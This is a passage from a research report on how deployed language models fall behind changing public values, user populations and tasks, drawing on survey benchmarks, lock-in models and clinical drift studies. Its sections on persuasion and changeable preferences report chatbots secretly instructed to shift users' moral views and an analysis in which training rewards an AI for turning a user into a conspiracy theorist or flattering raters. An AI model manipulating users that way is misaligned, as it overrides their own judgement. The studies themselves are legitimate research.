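*ChronoCulture* finds a much weaker lean towards the present. When the question named a country but no year, the predictions of six models were closest to the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases. Chance would produce many of those matches. Llama-3.3-70B's predictions were closest to the newest survey 55% of the time when there were two surveys to choose from, compared with 50% for a random pick, and 36% of the time when there were three or more, compared with 31% for a random pick.

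Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) measure the lag in years in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. They used ten World Values Survey questions to place 40 countries on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. When asked about a country with no year given, four models from 2026 placed it fairly close to its latest surveyed position. But the survey that best matched the model's answer was older than the latest one by an average of 4.5 years for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 4.7 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 for Claude Opus 4.8.

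These figures probably overstate how far behind the models are. The best-matching survey can be older than the latest one but never newer, so any large enough error may count as lag, whatever its cause. Most of the countries had three surveys and the rest had four. Choosing among them at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 surveys, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 for the models. The models' best matches were therefore more recent than random choice would produce, but a good part of the lag may be ordinary inaccuracy.

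### How much of the change they reproduce

*ChronoCulture* tests directly whether models can tell one period from another. Saha and colleagues took 408 questions from the two survey programmes and paired the oldest result in each country with the newest, which gave 10,360 pairs from 72 countries, covering 1985 to 2022. They asked six models to predict the answers for both years, in prompts that differed only in the year. For each model, they dropped the quarter of question and country combinations on which its prediction without a stated year was furthest from every survey, to avoid penalising it for change it had no chance of tracking.

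The table gives the range across the six models. The last column leaves out pairs for which the model gave the same prediction twice.

| Change in opinion | Distance between surveys | Share of all pairs | Both predictions within 0.10 | Same prediction for both years | Median share of the change reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | up to 0.03 | 25% | 54–80% | not given | not given |
| Moderate | 0.03 to 0.10 | 53% | 44–66% | 16–56% | 60–95% |
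| Strong | 0.10 to 0.20 | 18% | 23–37% | 12–46% | 38–50% |
| Very strong | 0.20 or more | 4% | 10–20% | 10–33% | 26–40% |

Even if a model ignored dates, its accuracy on both years would decrease further down the table, because a single answer cannot be close to two distant results. A better test is whether each prediction is closer to its own year's survey than to the other year's. Both predictions met this standard in only 9% to 15% of the pairs that had shifted. In 80% to 87% of those pairs, both predictions were closer to the same year's survey.

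Both predictions agreed with the older survey about as often as with the newer one, in 38% to 42% of shifted pairs for the older and 41% to 45% for the newer, depending on the model. The models therefore seem to blend opinions from several decades rather than reproduce those of a single past year, and the blend is closer to current opinion on some questions than on others.

When predictions for the two years did differ on the largest shifts, they mostly moved in the right direction but not far enough. GPT-5.4 was the least likely to give the same prediction for both years, yet on very strong shifts it typically reproduced only about a quarter of the change. The models also predicted changes in 30% to 36% of the stable pairs. Daryani and colleagues found the same mixed results on their map. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically covered 45% to 68%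 of the distance. Six other countries had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of 24 attempts.

Naming the year in the prompt helped little. In *ChronoCulture*, it moved 20% to 44% of predictions closer to that year's survey, depending on the model and the year, and moved a similar share further away. Where opinion had shifted very strongly, naming the older year reduced the distance by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, but naming the newer year made almost no difference. Daryani and colleagues also found almost no gain from naming the year of the latest survey. Putting today's date in the system prompt is therefore unlikely to bring a model's picture of public opinion up to date.

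Giving models real survey results works better. Liu and colleagues told eight models to answer as members of the Chinese public and gave them five examples of how Chinese respondents had answered. The average score rose from 0.81 to 0.86, and to 0.88 when the whole prompt was in Chinese. This suggests that retrieval could help with public opinion as it does with facts, provided a recent survey exists.

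Freezing cannot explain most of these failures, because nearly all the surveyed years came before the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models could have learned from writing from both periods but failed to distinguish them. They did worst on democracy and political engagement, where a deployer might worry most, getting both years right for only 17% of strong and very strong shifts, compared with 40% on family questions from the other survey programme. In the World Values Survey, they also did about twice as well on large shifts in Western countries (35%) as in the Middle East and North Africa or in South and Southeast Asia (16% each), even though they predicted stable opinions about equally well in Western and Middle Eastern countries.

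### How fast the public moves

The public's own movement limits how much a frozen model can lose. Let P be an answer that stays fixed, and let G_0 and G_1 be the public's answers at two dates. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

|W(P, G_1) − W(P, G_0)| ≤ W(G_0, G_1)

If the public moves by 0.05, the model's error can grow by at most 0.05. It can also shrink if the public moves towards the model. This may happen in practice, because Daryani and colleagues found that three of their four models placed countries further towards self-expression than the surveys did, and most countries have been moving in that direction.

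In the *ChronoCulture* data, about a quarter of the pairs were stable, about half moved moderately and about a fifth moved strongly or very strongly. Those changes took from a few years to about three decades. If a shift of 0.10, the top of the moderate range, took 20 years, public opinion would have moved by 0.005 a year, or 0.01 over a model's two-year service life. Two surveys of 500 people typically differ by 0.016 through sampling error alone, according to Saha and colleagues, so a survey of that size could not reliably detect the change. The models' existing errors are larger still. Before the weakest combinations were dropped, Llama-3.3-70B's undated predictions typically missed even the best-matching survey by 0.05 to 0.08, equivalent to at least ten years of change at this pace.

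Some opinions change much faster. In 2010, 46.5% of French respondents agreed that people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs. By 2020 only 17.4% did, a fall of 29.1 points, or about 2.9 points a year. At that rate, a model that matched French opinion exactly on release day would overstate agreement by about 6 points after two years in service. If its information about the public was already eight months old at release, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliable knowledge was, the error would be about 8 points. This question is in the fastest-changing fifth of questions, even counting only the change in its first two answer options.

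An even 2.9 points a year is a rough assumption, because two surveys can't show how opinion moved between them. Most of the change might have come in two or three years. In that case, a model frozen just before the change would soon be off by more than 20 points, while one frozen just after it would stay nearly right for the rest of the decade. Opinion can also reverse, as it did in the six countries that Daryani and colleagues identified, and an average across a reversal understates how fast opinion moved before and after it. In addition, the financial crisis was recent in 2010, and people may have been unusually anxious about prices and jobs. Part of the French change could then be that anxiety fading rather than a change in norms. Whether a model should follow either kind of change is a separate question.

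Freezing a model for two years probably does little harm by itself on most questions. A deployer should concentrate on the few subjects where opinion is moving quickly, such as those where a court ruling, a scandal or a war has recently changed people's minds. The deployer should retest the model on these subjects after the event instead of waiting for a fixed date.

### A model from 1930

The extreme case of outdated values is a model trained only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They used material drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period to teach it to hold a conversation. They warn that it reflects the culture and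 values of the texts it was trained on and can produce answers that offend users.

talkie illustrates that a model takes on values along with the text it learns from, and that nothing in the training corrects them for the passage of time. But the warning is a general one, and the announcement contains no measurement of the model's values. It would be hard to make one against the public of 1930, since modern opinion polling had barely begun. The developers did measure how badly the model predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The error rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. That is evidence about events and not morals, and it comes in decades, which are too coarse to show what happens in the first two years.

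The model is an imperfect picture even of 1930. Some later text got through the filters and gave it some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. The developers also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during training and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this inevitably gave it some modern habits, and an earlier, smaller version answered in numbered lists after the process. This is weak evidence that raters pull a model towards their own time, although using lists is a matter of style rather than values.

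A two-year-old chatbot has missed two years of change, whereas talkie has missed about 95. The chatbot's training text covers the period missing from talkie's, including the civil rights movement and the rise of the internet, and people rated its answers recently. Talkie's opinions, which may shock some readers, show how missing about a century of change affects a model's values, but one can't estimate the effect of missing two years by dividing that effect by fifty.

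### The test that is missing

All of these studies compare a model with the public's past values. The newest surveys in *ChronoCulture* are from 2022, because the next wave of the World Values Survey had not come out, and all six models are newer than that. To observe a frozen model falling behind, researchers would have to compare one fixed version with surveys taken after its training ended. Few, if any, have done this for social values.

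*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) comes closest to such a check, though it covers working practices rather than values. It reports how closely seven models reproduced yearly surveys of computer-security staff from 2017 to 2025. One of them was GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training data ends in 2021. The models did not do systematically worse on surveys conducted after their training cutoffs. This is weak evidence that freezing is harmless, because the models matched the surveys poorly in every year and so had little accuracy to lose.

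Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, used a record of models answering the same questions almost every day during the 2024 US presidential campaign. GPT-4o's estimate of how many voters viewed Donald Trump favourably never changed. Every model they could score overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, many of them by more than 20 points, and access to web search did not reliably correct this. But views of a candidate can swing within weeks, so a few months of data are weak evidence about slower changes in values. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that models trained on survey results could also predict survey waves they had not seen. It does not establish whether such models would capture changes in opinion over time.

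The data for a proper test is already available. Gong and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, with an American survey from 2022. They plan to use the survey's 2024 edition, which has been public since April 2025, in a later study. Anyone with a copy of an old open-weight model can already compare it with the 2024 edition.

A deployer can run a small version of this test with an exact snapshot of the model and a few repeated survey questions on the subjects that users ask about. The snapshot must be exact because a new version may shift politically for unrelated reasons. For each question, the tester measures how far the model is from the latest survey, then subtracts how far it is from the survey nearest its release. A positive result means the model has fallen behind on that question, and a negative one means the public has moved closer to it. Results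 within about 0.03 of zero could come from sampling error alone. The tester should also give the model some practical cases and have people from the relevant public judge its advice, because accurate percentages do not guarantee acceptable advice.

By the triangle inequality, if the model's recorded error has grown by more than public opinion moved between the two surveys, the model's answers must have changed too. The tester should then check for a different prompt, random variation between runs or an unannounced update before attributing the increase to the model's age.

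## Deciding which values it should be held to

A survey can show that a model and the public disagree, but not which is right. A model that has fallen behind public opinion is misaligned only if it ought to follow public opinion, and it could be held to other standards.

Two changes in opinion help to compare them. In Gallup polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, 20% in 1968 and 94% in 2021. In the Bangladeshi surveys described earlier, support for army rule rose from 7% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. Nearly everyone now sees the American change as an improvement, and people who value elected government will see the Bangladeshi one as a decline. (Saying so already takes a moral position, but nobody can test a moral standard without taking one somewhere.)

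An American chatbot frozen at the earlier date, with the views most common in the country at the time, would advise mixed couples not to marry. A Bangladeshi chatbot frozen the same way would tell people that army rule is a bad idea.

### Four standards

The simplest standard is what most people think now. Pollsters can measure it, and developers have no special moral authority, so it seems presumptuous for their model to overrule the public it serves. By this standard the American chatbot becomes misaligned, but very late. Approval of mixed marriages did not pass 50% until the 1990s, so the chatbot's bad advice would have counted as aligned for more than thirty years. Most Bangladeshis still thought army rule was bad in 2018, so a model that gives the majority's answer would not need to change. A model meant to reflect the whole spread of opinion would have to become friendlier to army rule,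 which would make it worse than the frozen model.

Developers also tend to learn what people want from ratings, which are a poor record of considered opinion. Spizzirri points out that a rating only records which answer somebody picked in a particular setting. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some had simplified their way of deciding, while others seemed to answer partly at random. A model retrained on the latest answers would learn from changes caused by tiredness as well as from real changes of opinion.

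Fixed principles, such as honesty or equal treatment, protect a model's alignment when the public's values change for the worse. The Bangladeshi chatbot stays aligned if elected government is among its principles. The right principles are hard to choose, however. A model held to racial equality would have given the right advice in 1958, before most Americans accepted that principle. But a committee writing down the principles of its day might well have included racial separation, and freezing the model would then have preserved the mistake. Principles written by one developer may also make communities more alike. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), presents a mathematical model in which such principles made communities less distinct even when the communities had little influence on one another.

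Another standard is the values that people would hold if they knew more and thought for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a version of this in 2004 called coherent extrapolated volition. Under this standard, both the public and the rule-writers can be wrong. The American chatbot would probably fail it even in 1958, because common objections to mixed marriage rested on false beliefs about race. The Bangladeshi chatbot would probably meet it, though some people may have changed their minds for good reasons after living under bad elected governments. But nobody can observe what people would value after ideal reflection, so whoever estimates it can slip in their own opinions.

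The fourth standard is whatever a legitimate process, such as a legislature or a court, last decided. People who disagree can often accept such a decision because they had a chance to contest it, and testers can use its dated text. The US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, so the American chatbot would have failed this standard decades before it failed the majority standard. Before 1967, the chatbot's view would have matched the law in many states. The Bangladeshi chatbot stays aligned while the law requires elected government. If the army seized power and then legalised its own rule, the chatbot's alignment would depend on what "legitimate" means, which the standard doesn't define. The law also doesn't cover most of what people ask a chatbot.

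A frozen model is therefore better than an updated one when public values have declined since its training, or when it follows a sound principle that the public has not yet accepted. A deployer can use different standards for different requests: the law for questions it answers, a few fixed principles for grave harms, and current opinion for manners and wording. On contested moral questions, where reflection might lead to any of several conclusions, the model can set out the arguments instead of giving a verdict. A gap between the model's answers and survey results then counts as a fault only for requests where current opinion is the standard. Who may change the standard is a separate question that belongs with the decision to update the model.

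### Training a model to keep up with moral change

Some researchers want models to learn how values change, so that they can follow those changes or even anticipate them. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides texts, models and tests for this purpose. It describes the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly with incomplete information. The hidden state s_n is what people value at step n. The AI takes an action a_n, such as asking a question, and sees only people's responses. People's values then change with probabilities T(s_{n+1} | s_n, a_n), and a score U rates the whole sequence. Because T depends on a_n, the AI can influence the values it is trying to learn.

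The team collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English, and used it to fine-tune two sizes of the open model Llama 3 for each century from the 13th to the 21st. The 18 models represent the people of their time. The team scored each model on 19 scales based on its answers to thousands of moral questions, so that software can compute how similar two models' values are.

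These stand-ins are rough. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, so its 13th-century version is a modern model further trained on medieval text. Talkie's training text, by contrast, came almost entirely from before 1931. *ProgressGym* acknowledges that its models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

The framework has three tasks. In PG-Follow, the AI receives new preference data each century and scores points for matching that century's values. In PG-Predict, it scores points for matching the values of later centuries as well. In PG-Coevolve, the AI's answers become training data for the simulated people, and the score depends on how close their values come to those that real people held later in history.

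The table compares three ways of updating the AI, each of which restarts from the original model every century. RLHF trains a second model to predict people's ratings, then trains the AI to get high predicted ratings. DPO trains the AI directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better, but only scores on the same task are comparable.

| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, RLHF | Coevolve, DPO |
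|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on current values | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 | 38.65 | 36.65 |
| Project the trend one century ahead | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 | failed | 36.54 |
| Project the trend two centuries ahead | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 | failed | 38.96 |

With DPO, projecting future values made little difference, and following current values was slightly better even at prediction. With RLHF, projecting future values helped a lot on the first two tasks, but the model failed on the third. Building each update on the previous one was sometimes much worse than starting again. With RLHF and a one-century projection, the PG-Follow score fell from 6.24 to 0.58 when updates were built this way. The researchers call their results exploratory and far from conclusive. Every method they compared retrains the model, so the scores don't show how much a frozen one would lose.

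A deeper problem is that the scoring in PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve treats whatever came later as progress. That is right about mixed marriage in America but wrong about army rule in Bangladesh, so someone still has to decide which changes were improvements.

Progress since then has been modest. In *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, Qiu sought money to continue the work, arguing that it would be premature to lock in today's values while people remain confused about consciousness and the foundations of ethics. He estimated that fewer than three full-time researchers in AI safety worked on the problem. His appeal raised no money. The main advances have been in studying how AI might keep values from changing.

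### How values could lock in

Value lock-in happens when one set of values becomes so dominant that the alternatives fade away. AI could cause this through a feedback loop in which a widely used model repeats the values of its training period, its users absorb them, and their writing and preferences become training data for the next model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that the loop also makes people overconfident, because they hear their own opinions back from the AI and mistake them for independent support.

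Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity from their own evidence. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

the group never reaches the truth, however much evidence it gathers. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. A population of millions doesn't automatically meet the condition, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

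While a model is frozen, λ₁ is zero, so the feedback loop cannot operate. In this account, the danger comes from repeatedly updating the model on data from people whom the previous version influenced.

The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy read all the opinions, merged them and presented the result as expert knowledge. Opinions on all four topics ended up bunched near one end of the scale. But the copies were all the same model and received no outside evidence, so they may have come to agree much more easily than real people would.

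*The Lock-in Hypothesis* measures how varied the moral, political and religious ideas were in real users' messages, using WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of variety pointed downwards after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

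This evidence only weakly supports the loop. The researchers are not certain why the drops occurred, and they did not show that the new versions had learned from earlier users. People's chatbot messages are also a poor guide to their values, since someone who stops asking about religion may still hold the same beliefs.

A model could also hold people back without any loop. Tomašev and colleagues describe a user with values V, a society whose conditions favour values E, and an assistant with a picture M of what the user values:

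dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here α is the assistant's influence, w is how quickly the user adapts to society, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. If E moves at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind by (1 + α/λ) × v/w, so an assistant with α equal to λ doubles the lag. If the assistant never updates, λ is zero and the lag keeps growing. In that case, under the first equation and the paper's default values of α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the user's values move at only a third of society's speed.

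The user may not notice, because in this model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date. If institutions follow public opinion, they adapt more slowly too. But the model's default settings are assumed rather than measured. The model also defines E as the right place to be, so a Bangladeshi who went on supporting elected government would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. Their remedy is an assistant that reduces its influence and learns faster when the user is out of step with society, though they warn that rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth. Such an assistant would also need to know E, so someone would first have to decide which values are right.

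### Whether people absorb a model's values

Both accounts of lock-in require people to adopt the model's values. A chatbot can change people's moral judgements when instructed to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults discuss wrongdoing with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their views. When it argued for leniency, their average rating of how immoral the acts were fell from 7.5 out of 9 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. A neutral chatbot had no such effect. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) offers a reason AI persuades people. His participants argued back less when they believed they were talking to an AI, apparently because they thought its position was fixed.

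The effects are much smaller in conditions closer to ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The effects of open persuasion also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted the same people again months later.

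Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans think through other people's dilemmas. Most did so in conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had no instructions to persuade them. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal interests such as achievement, but the shift had largely disappeared by the next task, and people's values did not become detectably more alike. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more broadly that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in the real world.

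This is good evidence against rapid lock-in but weaker evidence against slow lock-in. French opinion on the environment, one of the faster changes in the survey data, moved by about 2.9 points a year. A push of 1 point every eight weeks would exceed that if the effects added up and never faded. Most of the effect probably does fade, and an ordinary chatbot doesn't steadily argue against one of its users' opinions. Still, none of these experiments lasted long enough to rule out a small influence that builds up over years.

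### Preferences that the AI can change

Even if a developer could update a model every day to match what its users currently want, the model would still have helped to shape those wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would score the first showing at −100 but, once converted, would score each later one at +100. An AI that maximises the total of Bob's scores would therefore be 100 points ahead after three steps, so its training rewards it for converting him.

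Write θ_t for Bob's state of mind at step t, and R for the score he would give in that state. This AI maximises

Σ R_{θ_t}(what happens at step t).

Replacing θ_t with θ_0 gives an AI that evaluates everything by Bob's original preferences, much as a frozen model might. It leaves the original Bob alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, the AI keeps him that way, and if he later changes his mind, it tries to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the AI periodically may not fix this, because the converted Bob will say that he likes things as they are.

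Frequent updating moves a system away from people's original preferences and towards their current ones. Whether this rewards manipulation depends on how the model is trained. If the developer rewards the model for the approval it wins over weeks or months, the model can get more reward by changing the users. Rewarding one answer at a time removes that incentive, but the model can still gain from swaying a rater within a single answer through flattery or a confident tone.

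Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including one that relies on a single privileged set of preferences, as coherent extrapolated volition does. Each objective either rewarded unwanted influence in some example or was too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one allows the AI to take only actions that every version of the person would prefer to the AI doing nothing, and in Bob's case no action qualifies. The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in practice.

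Updating therefore does not remove the problem of changing values. A new version may match its users' values better because it has learned from them or because the old version changed those values, and the users' ratings look the same in both cases. A developer can partly distinguish the two by also collecting judgements from similar people who have not used the model. If only the users' opinions have changed, the developer should find out why before training the next version on those opinions.

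## Checking whether its users and uses have changed

Even if every fact and norm stayed the same, a frozen model could become less aligned because different people started using it, or because the same people brought it new tasks. To test for this, a deployer compares old requests with new ones and retests the model where they differ:

1. Keep the requests from the release tests, and label each with its task, its language and anything known about the user.
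2. Draw a random sample of recent requests and label them the same way.
3. List the groups and tasks that have grown or that the release tests hardly covered.
4. Test the same model on several hundred requests from each group or task on the list, using the original marking scheme.
5. Rerun the original tests. If the score has changed by more than random variation would explain, something in the deployed system has changed too.

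If a model fails on 5% of a group's requests, a tester needs to mark about 450 of them to measure that rate to within 2 percentage points. If the group sends only 2% of the traffic, a tester who picked requests at random from all traffic would have to mark about 23,000 to get 450 from that group. Sampling each group separately requires marking far fewer requests.

A retest can show that the model does badly with a new group but not why. The tester can translate some of the original requests into the group's language, or rewrite them in its style, and run them again. If the model fails on these, the cause is how the group writes. If it succeeds, the group is probably asking for harder things.

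### Why a steady average is not enough

In the earlier example with vulnerable users, the overall failure rate rose. That rate can also stay the same while a growing minority suffers more failures, as in this hypothetical case.

| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share at release | Share two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes and other easy questions | 0.5% | 30% | 50% |
| Office work | 2% | 65% | 40% |
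| Health questions from people without a doctor | 8% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall failure rate | | 1.85% | 1.85% |

A deployer who watches only the overall failure rate would see no change, because the growth in easy questions cancels out the growth in health questions. But the health group's share of all failures has nearly doubled, from 22% to 43%, and its failures are probably the most harmful.

### How fast the mix changes

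A chatbot's users and uses can change greatly during a two-year service life. The figures below come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's summary of that study (*How people are using ChatGPT*), Rijo's report on OpenAI's later data (*Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026), and Anthropic's March 2026 report on Claude's chat service.

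| Share | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages unrelated to work | 53% (mid-2024) | over 70% (mid-2025) | Chatterji and colleagues |
| ChatGPT users with typically feminine names | 37% (January 2024) | 52% (July 2025) | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT requests for help with writing | 34% (July 2024) | 21% (September 2026) | Rijo |
| Claude conversations for personal use | 35% (November 2025) | 42% (February 2026) | Anthropic |
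| Claude conversations for coursework | 19% (November 2025) | 12% (February 2026) | Anthropic |

More than two-thirds of the growth in ChatGPT's non-work messages came from changes among existing users, so a deployer who tracked only new accounts would have missed most of it. The users have also changed. By June 2026, over half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that in France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

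These categories are broad, and a change in them does harm only if the model handles the growing uses worse than the shrinking ones. Some of the change may also come from people switching products, since the dataset behind Rijo's figures, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), leaves out business accounts and the company's coding tool, Codex.

Weekly and yearly cycles in use can look like lasting change. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Schoolwork questions to ChatGPT fall by half over the winter break, according to Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*. Student holidays explain part of the drop in coursework in the table. A tester should therefore sample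 whole weeks and, as with tests of knowledge, compare the same season in different years.

New users can lower a model's success rate even when they bring no new tasks. Anthropic's March report compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude, and about 3 points more likely when both groups asked for the same kind of thing. If newcomers' share of conversations grew by 20 points, a 5-point gap would lower the average success rate by 1 point. Some of the gap may exist because people who got poor results stopped using Claude, leaving mostly satisfied users in the longer-standing group.

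### Testing models on requests they were not trained for

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tests how much a mismatch between training requests and later requests matters. Its framework, LENS, uses 479,000 English requests from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations mentioned earlier, sent between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers divided the requests by date, region and type of user, based on how early people started sending requests and how many they sent per day.

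They measured the similarity of two sets of requests mainly with a score called MAUVE. It represents each request as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, groups similar requests together, and compares how common each group is in the two sets. A score near 1 means the sets are alike, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other, which shows what to expect when nothing has changed.

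Seegmiller and Preum then fine-tuned small models on one set of requests, with answers from OpenAI's models, and tested them on another set. They compared each model with one that started from the same weights but was fine-tuned on requests like those in the test. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer. The table shows average results over 192 pairings of training and test sets.

| How the training and test requests differed | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival | Tied |
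|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper summarises these results as a "73% average loss", meaning that the mismatched models lost an average of 73% of comparisons, not that their answers became 73% worse.

The effect of time alone was modest, with a 7-point gap between losses and wins, though it tended to grow as the training data got older. The training data of the two models in these comparisons overlapped by some months, which probably narrowed the gap. In a small sample that the researchers read themselves, later requests were longer and included more explicit formatting instructions, so users may have been asking for similar things but expecting more.

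By the MAUVE score, requests from different types of user were more alike than requests from different dates, yet the mismatched models lost about twice as often. Repetition may explain part of this, because some heavy users sent the same template many times with small changes. A rival model could therefore have been trained on near-copies of the test requests, even after the researchers removed exact duplicates. A tester can use a similarity score to decide where to look, but it doesn't reliably predict how badly the model will do there.

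LENS tested three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, each fine-tuned on at most 10,000 requests. The largest did no better than the others. The findings apply most directly to a small specialised model that a company has trained on its first customers' requests and then opened to new ones. A large general chatbot would probably lose less because it has learned from a much wider range of people. GPT-4o judged the answers mainly on how useful and accurate they were, so the study does not measure how often a mismatch leads to harm.

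### What medicine has learned from fixed models

Medical researchers have followed fixed prediction models for far longer than anyone has followed a chatbot. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict a patient's risk of sudden kidney damage during a hospital stay. They used records of patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested the models on patients from the next nine years.

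The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before. Given one patient who developed the condition and one who did not, a model rated the first as higher risk about three times in four. But all seven increasingly overstated the risk. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, which reviews this work, the share of patients who developed the condition fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. A model that kept predicting the original average would have overstated the risk by about a quarter.

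The overstatement grew over time in the models based on regression, a traditional statistical method, but stayed small in the machine learning models. But *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical forecasting, describes other studies in which the risks predicted by regression models often stayed more accurate than those predicted by some machine learning models when conditions changed. Hospitals therefore cannot rely on either type of model to stay accurate over time.

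A more serious case is EuroSCORE, a formula for predicting deaths after heart surgery. The same review of validation work reports its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the formula predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. The patients had apparently become riskier by the formula's standards while surgery became safer, so the right answers had changed as well as the users.

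Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested whether models get worse as they age. They applied four common types of model to each of 32 datasets, which covered weather, flight delays, share prices and waiting times at hospital clinics. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments, training a model on one year of data and testing it at a later date. Performance declined with age in 91% of the combinations.

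That percentage does not measure how serious the declines were. Some were gradual, while others came suddenly after a long period of good results, and one model could fail on data that another still handled well. Sometimes the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew. Vela and colleagues deliberately chose data without abrupt changes, so a deployer cannot assume a model is safe because its inputs look steady.

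A decline in accuracy may also make no practical difference. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at different hospitals. The models' ranking of patients stayed stable over the years. The predicted risks for sepsis and delirium drifted away from the real rates, but this did not affect the models' clinical usefulness, which the researchers estimated by weighing correct alerts against false ones.

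The speed of decline in these studies does not apply to language models. Each clinical model learned from a narrow set of records and outputs a single number. A language model has learned from far more varied material, and an operator can describe its new users in its instructions. But its failures are harder to detect and repair. A hospital soon finds out whether a patient developed kidney damage, and it can often correct overstated risks by rescaling the model's predictions. A chatbot's deployer rarely learns what happened after a user took the chatbot's advice, and it can't fix open-ended text by rescaling a number.

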